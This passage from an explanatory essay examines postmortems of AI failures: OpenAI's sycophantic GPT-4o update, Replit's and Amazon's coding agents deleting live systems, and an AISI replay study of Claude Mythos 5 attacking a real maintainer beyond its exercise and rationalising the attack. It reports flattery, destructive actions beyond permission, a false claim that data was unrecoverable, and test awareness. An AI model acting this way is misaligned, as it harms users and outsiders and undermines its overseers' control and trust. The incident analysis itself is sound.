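OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called this account "relatively thin".

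On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation of the sycophancy problem. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

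Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared this account to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have contributed. It doesn't report having trained versions of the model without some of the changes. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions (2 × 2 × 2), and the update contained more than three.

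OpenAI could act to reduce the sycophancy before settling its cause. It first changed the system prompt and then restored the previous model, a rollback that took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version removes every change made since, including any improvements.

According to the postmortem, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it now calls "the wrong call". OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy and says it will block releases over behavior problems even when the measurements look good.

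The testers' doubts seem more important now than they could have seemed at the time. They were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose they had doubts about 10 of 50 updates, including the only two bad ones. Blocking all 10 would prevent both failures but also hold back eight good updates. That might be worthwhile, but an account of one bad update isn't enough to tell how many good ones would be held back.

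### User error or AI error

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database of business contacts, even though he had ordered a code freeze, which meant it should change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post quoting a Fast Company article, credits Replit.

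According to the article, people who build software by instructing an AI may "overestimate or misunderstand" what agents can do, which would be a reason to train users. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead blamed the product. The agent had been working on an app in development but could delete data from the live one, which he said "should never be possible". In response, Replit gave development and live apps separate databases. It also improved its tools for restoring data and planned a mode in which the agent discusses changes without making them.

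According to NDTV, Masad used the same post to announce the work on separate databases and to promise a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit could choose this safeguard before it knew why the agent had ignored the code freeze, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores an order to change nothing.

According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so changes made there don't "directly" modify live data. But if the agent writes faulty code and the user publishes it, that code could damage live data, so the user still needs backups and tests.

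Amazon faced a dispute over similar facts in 2026. A customer-facing system at AWS, its cloud computing division, had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. The Financial Times reported, citing four unnamed people, that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild what it was working on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's response that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI.

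These explanations are compatible. Either tighter permissions or a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented the interruption, so both the loose permissions and Kiro's decision to delete the system count as causes.

Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could cause the same interruption. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the error but objected that an AI agent actually made it. The choice of safeguard depends on how often each would make it. If, to use invented rates, engineers with the same permissions would delete a live system once in 100,000 changes and an agent once in 1,000, stricter limits for the agent would be justified. One interruption isn't enough to estimate the real rates.

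The tools reportedly had the same permissions as their operators, and nobody had to review their changes. AWS began requiring a second engineer to review changes afterwards. A reviewer can stop a destructive change whether a person or an agent proposes it, so adding this safeguard doesn't show which explanation Amazon believed internally.

AWS wrote its own report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the account of AWS, which sells Kiro, against those of anonymous sources, who may have their own reasons for blaming the tool.

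The argument resumed in March, when Amazon held a meeting about a "trend of incidents" in its online business (Rogelberg, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that someone had deleted this reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It is unclear from the public reports whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing fact.

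### Replaying an incident to test its cause

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, went further than these companies in testing an explanation. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with a simulated target. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to get harmful code into a real software project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

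One possible explanation was that the model had mistaken the maintainer for a fictional part of the exercise. It had called the people it targeted "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI's researchers still didn't know how far the model had believed the scenario was fictional. If a mistaken belief was the cause, telling the model the truth should have stopped it.

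Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary to fit the context window. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

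They also asked the model separately about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, to check whether it had understood the new information. After about four additions, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

The information changed the model's answers to questions but not its behavior during the task, which is strong evidence that the error was not caused by a simple misunderstanding. A shop could likewise correct its chatbot's answers in a test conversation and wrongly assume that the chatbot would also handle refunds correctly.

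The misunderstanding explanation may still be partly right. During some replays, the model again reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, despite contrary information in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favored conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred from a file of instructions for AI assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

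The researchers know less about where this tendency came from. They suspect that training favored completing tasks, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence "relatively indirect". Replay gave them a firm reason to doubt one explanation but did not fully confirm another. They also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its actions.

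Järviniemi and colleagues next added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The order worked far better than information about the maintainer, but it was not reliable enough to protect a real person. They note that such limits would often appear in the system prompt or the user's request instead, so an order placed there might work differently.

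As its main safeguard, AISI has strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests and no longer gives models internet access by default. This safeguard doesn't depend on the model's beliefs or motives. AISI holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to test whether the problem went beyond one incident. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, while two models never attempted it. Some of these figures are hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that the results it received were fabricated.

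Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, and Mythos 5.1 attempted the final step in only 0.3% of runs. But they also recognized more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. To separate the two, researchers would need exercises realistic enough that the newer models don't suspect a test.

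Both organizations have an interest in the answer. Anthropic benefits if its training made the models safer. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and disabled some safety filters. A focus on the models' faults could draw attention away from that set-up. However, AISI also calls better security essential and is sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

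The clothing shop's manager could replay her chatbot's error on a smaller scale. She would need the complete input from the customer's conversation, including the text of any page the chatbot had retrieved. She could then run the same question 20 times with last year's policy page and 20 times without it. If the chatbot answers "30 days" in 18 runs with the page and 2 without it, the page is very probably a cause. If it gives that answer in 18 runs with the page and 17 without it, removing the page will achieve little. She should also check the input from the runs without the page to confirm that the old rule is gone, since another page might repeat it.

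### Stopping at one cause

Engineers often call the fault at the start of a failure its "root cause", which suggests that there is only one. In most of these cases, several different changes could have prevented the same error:

| Failure | A cause the organization emphasized | Another change that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's answer about rocks | Satire on an otherwise serious website | Showing no overview when almost no good pages exist |
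| Air Canada's refund rule | The customer didn't follow the procedure | Comparing the chatbot's replies with the policy page |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness | A bug in the deletion of old reasoning | Testing sessions that a user had left idle |
| OpenAI's sycophantic update | Changes to training that combined badly | Testing for sycophancy before release |
| The AWS interruption | Misconfigured access controls | Requiring a second engineer to approve the change |

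Some of these organizations also named the second change, and Google and OpenAI adopted theirs. An organization that names only one cause can leave the others in place. If AWS had corrected the permissions for only one system, an agent could have deleted another with the same weakness.

The cause a company names also affects who has to act. "User error" leads to training for engineers, while a fault in Kiro would require Amazon to fix a product it sells. An explanation can be true even if it suits the company, as when Google had a commercial reason to deny hallucination but the satirical page did exist. Readers can give more weight to an explanation when outsiders can check it, or when the company reports a test that could have proved it wrong.

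Fixes for the same error can also differ in how many other errors they prevent. Suppose the manager has records of 50 wrong answers. Deleting the old returns page would have prevented 4 of them, and giving every policy page an expiry date would have prevented 12. The old page may well have caused the error about the coat, but deleting it would do less to prevent future errors than adding expiry dates would.

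Testing a safeguard on a known failure can make it look better than it is. After Anthropic found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, it had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewers access to more of the code. But Anthropic already knew that the code in this test contained a serious bug. In daily use, a reviewer also sees many harmless changes, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of those Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag.

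Postmortems can also miss incidents. When Anthropic searched its records for tests in which models had reached the real internet, it used an AI agent to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August 2026 while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

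Most AI errors never receive this much attention. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated after many users complained, and Air Canada's error reached a tribunal because one customer pursued it for more than a year. If a customer accepts a 30-day deadline without complaining, the shop has nothing to investigate. Even if the customer complains, the shop may not have kept a copy of the page its chatbot read. The manager can then record the old page only as a possible cause, and starting to save the chatbot's inputs would be more useful than settling on an explanation.
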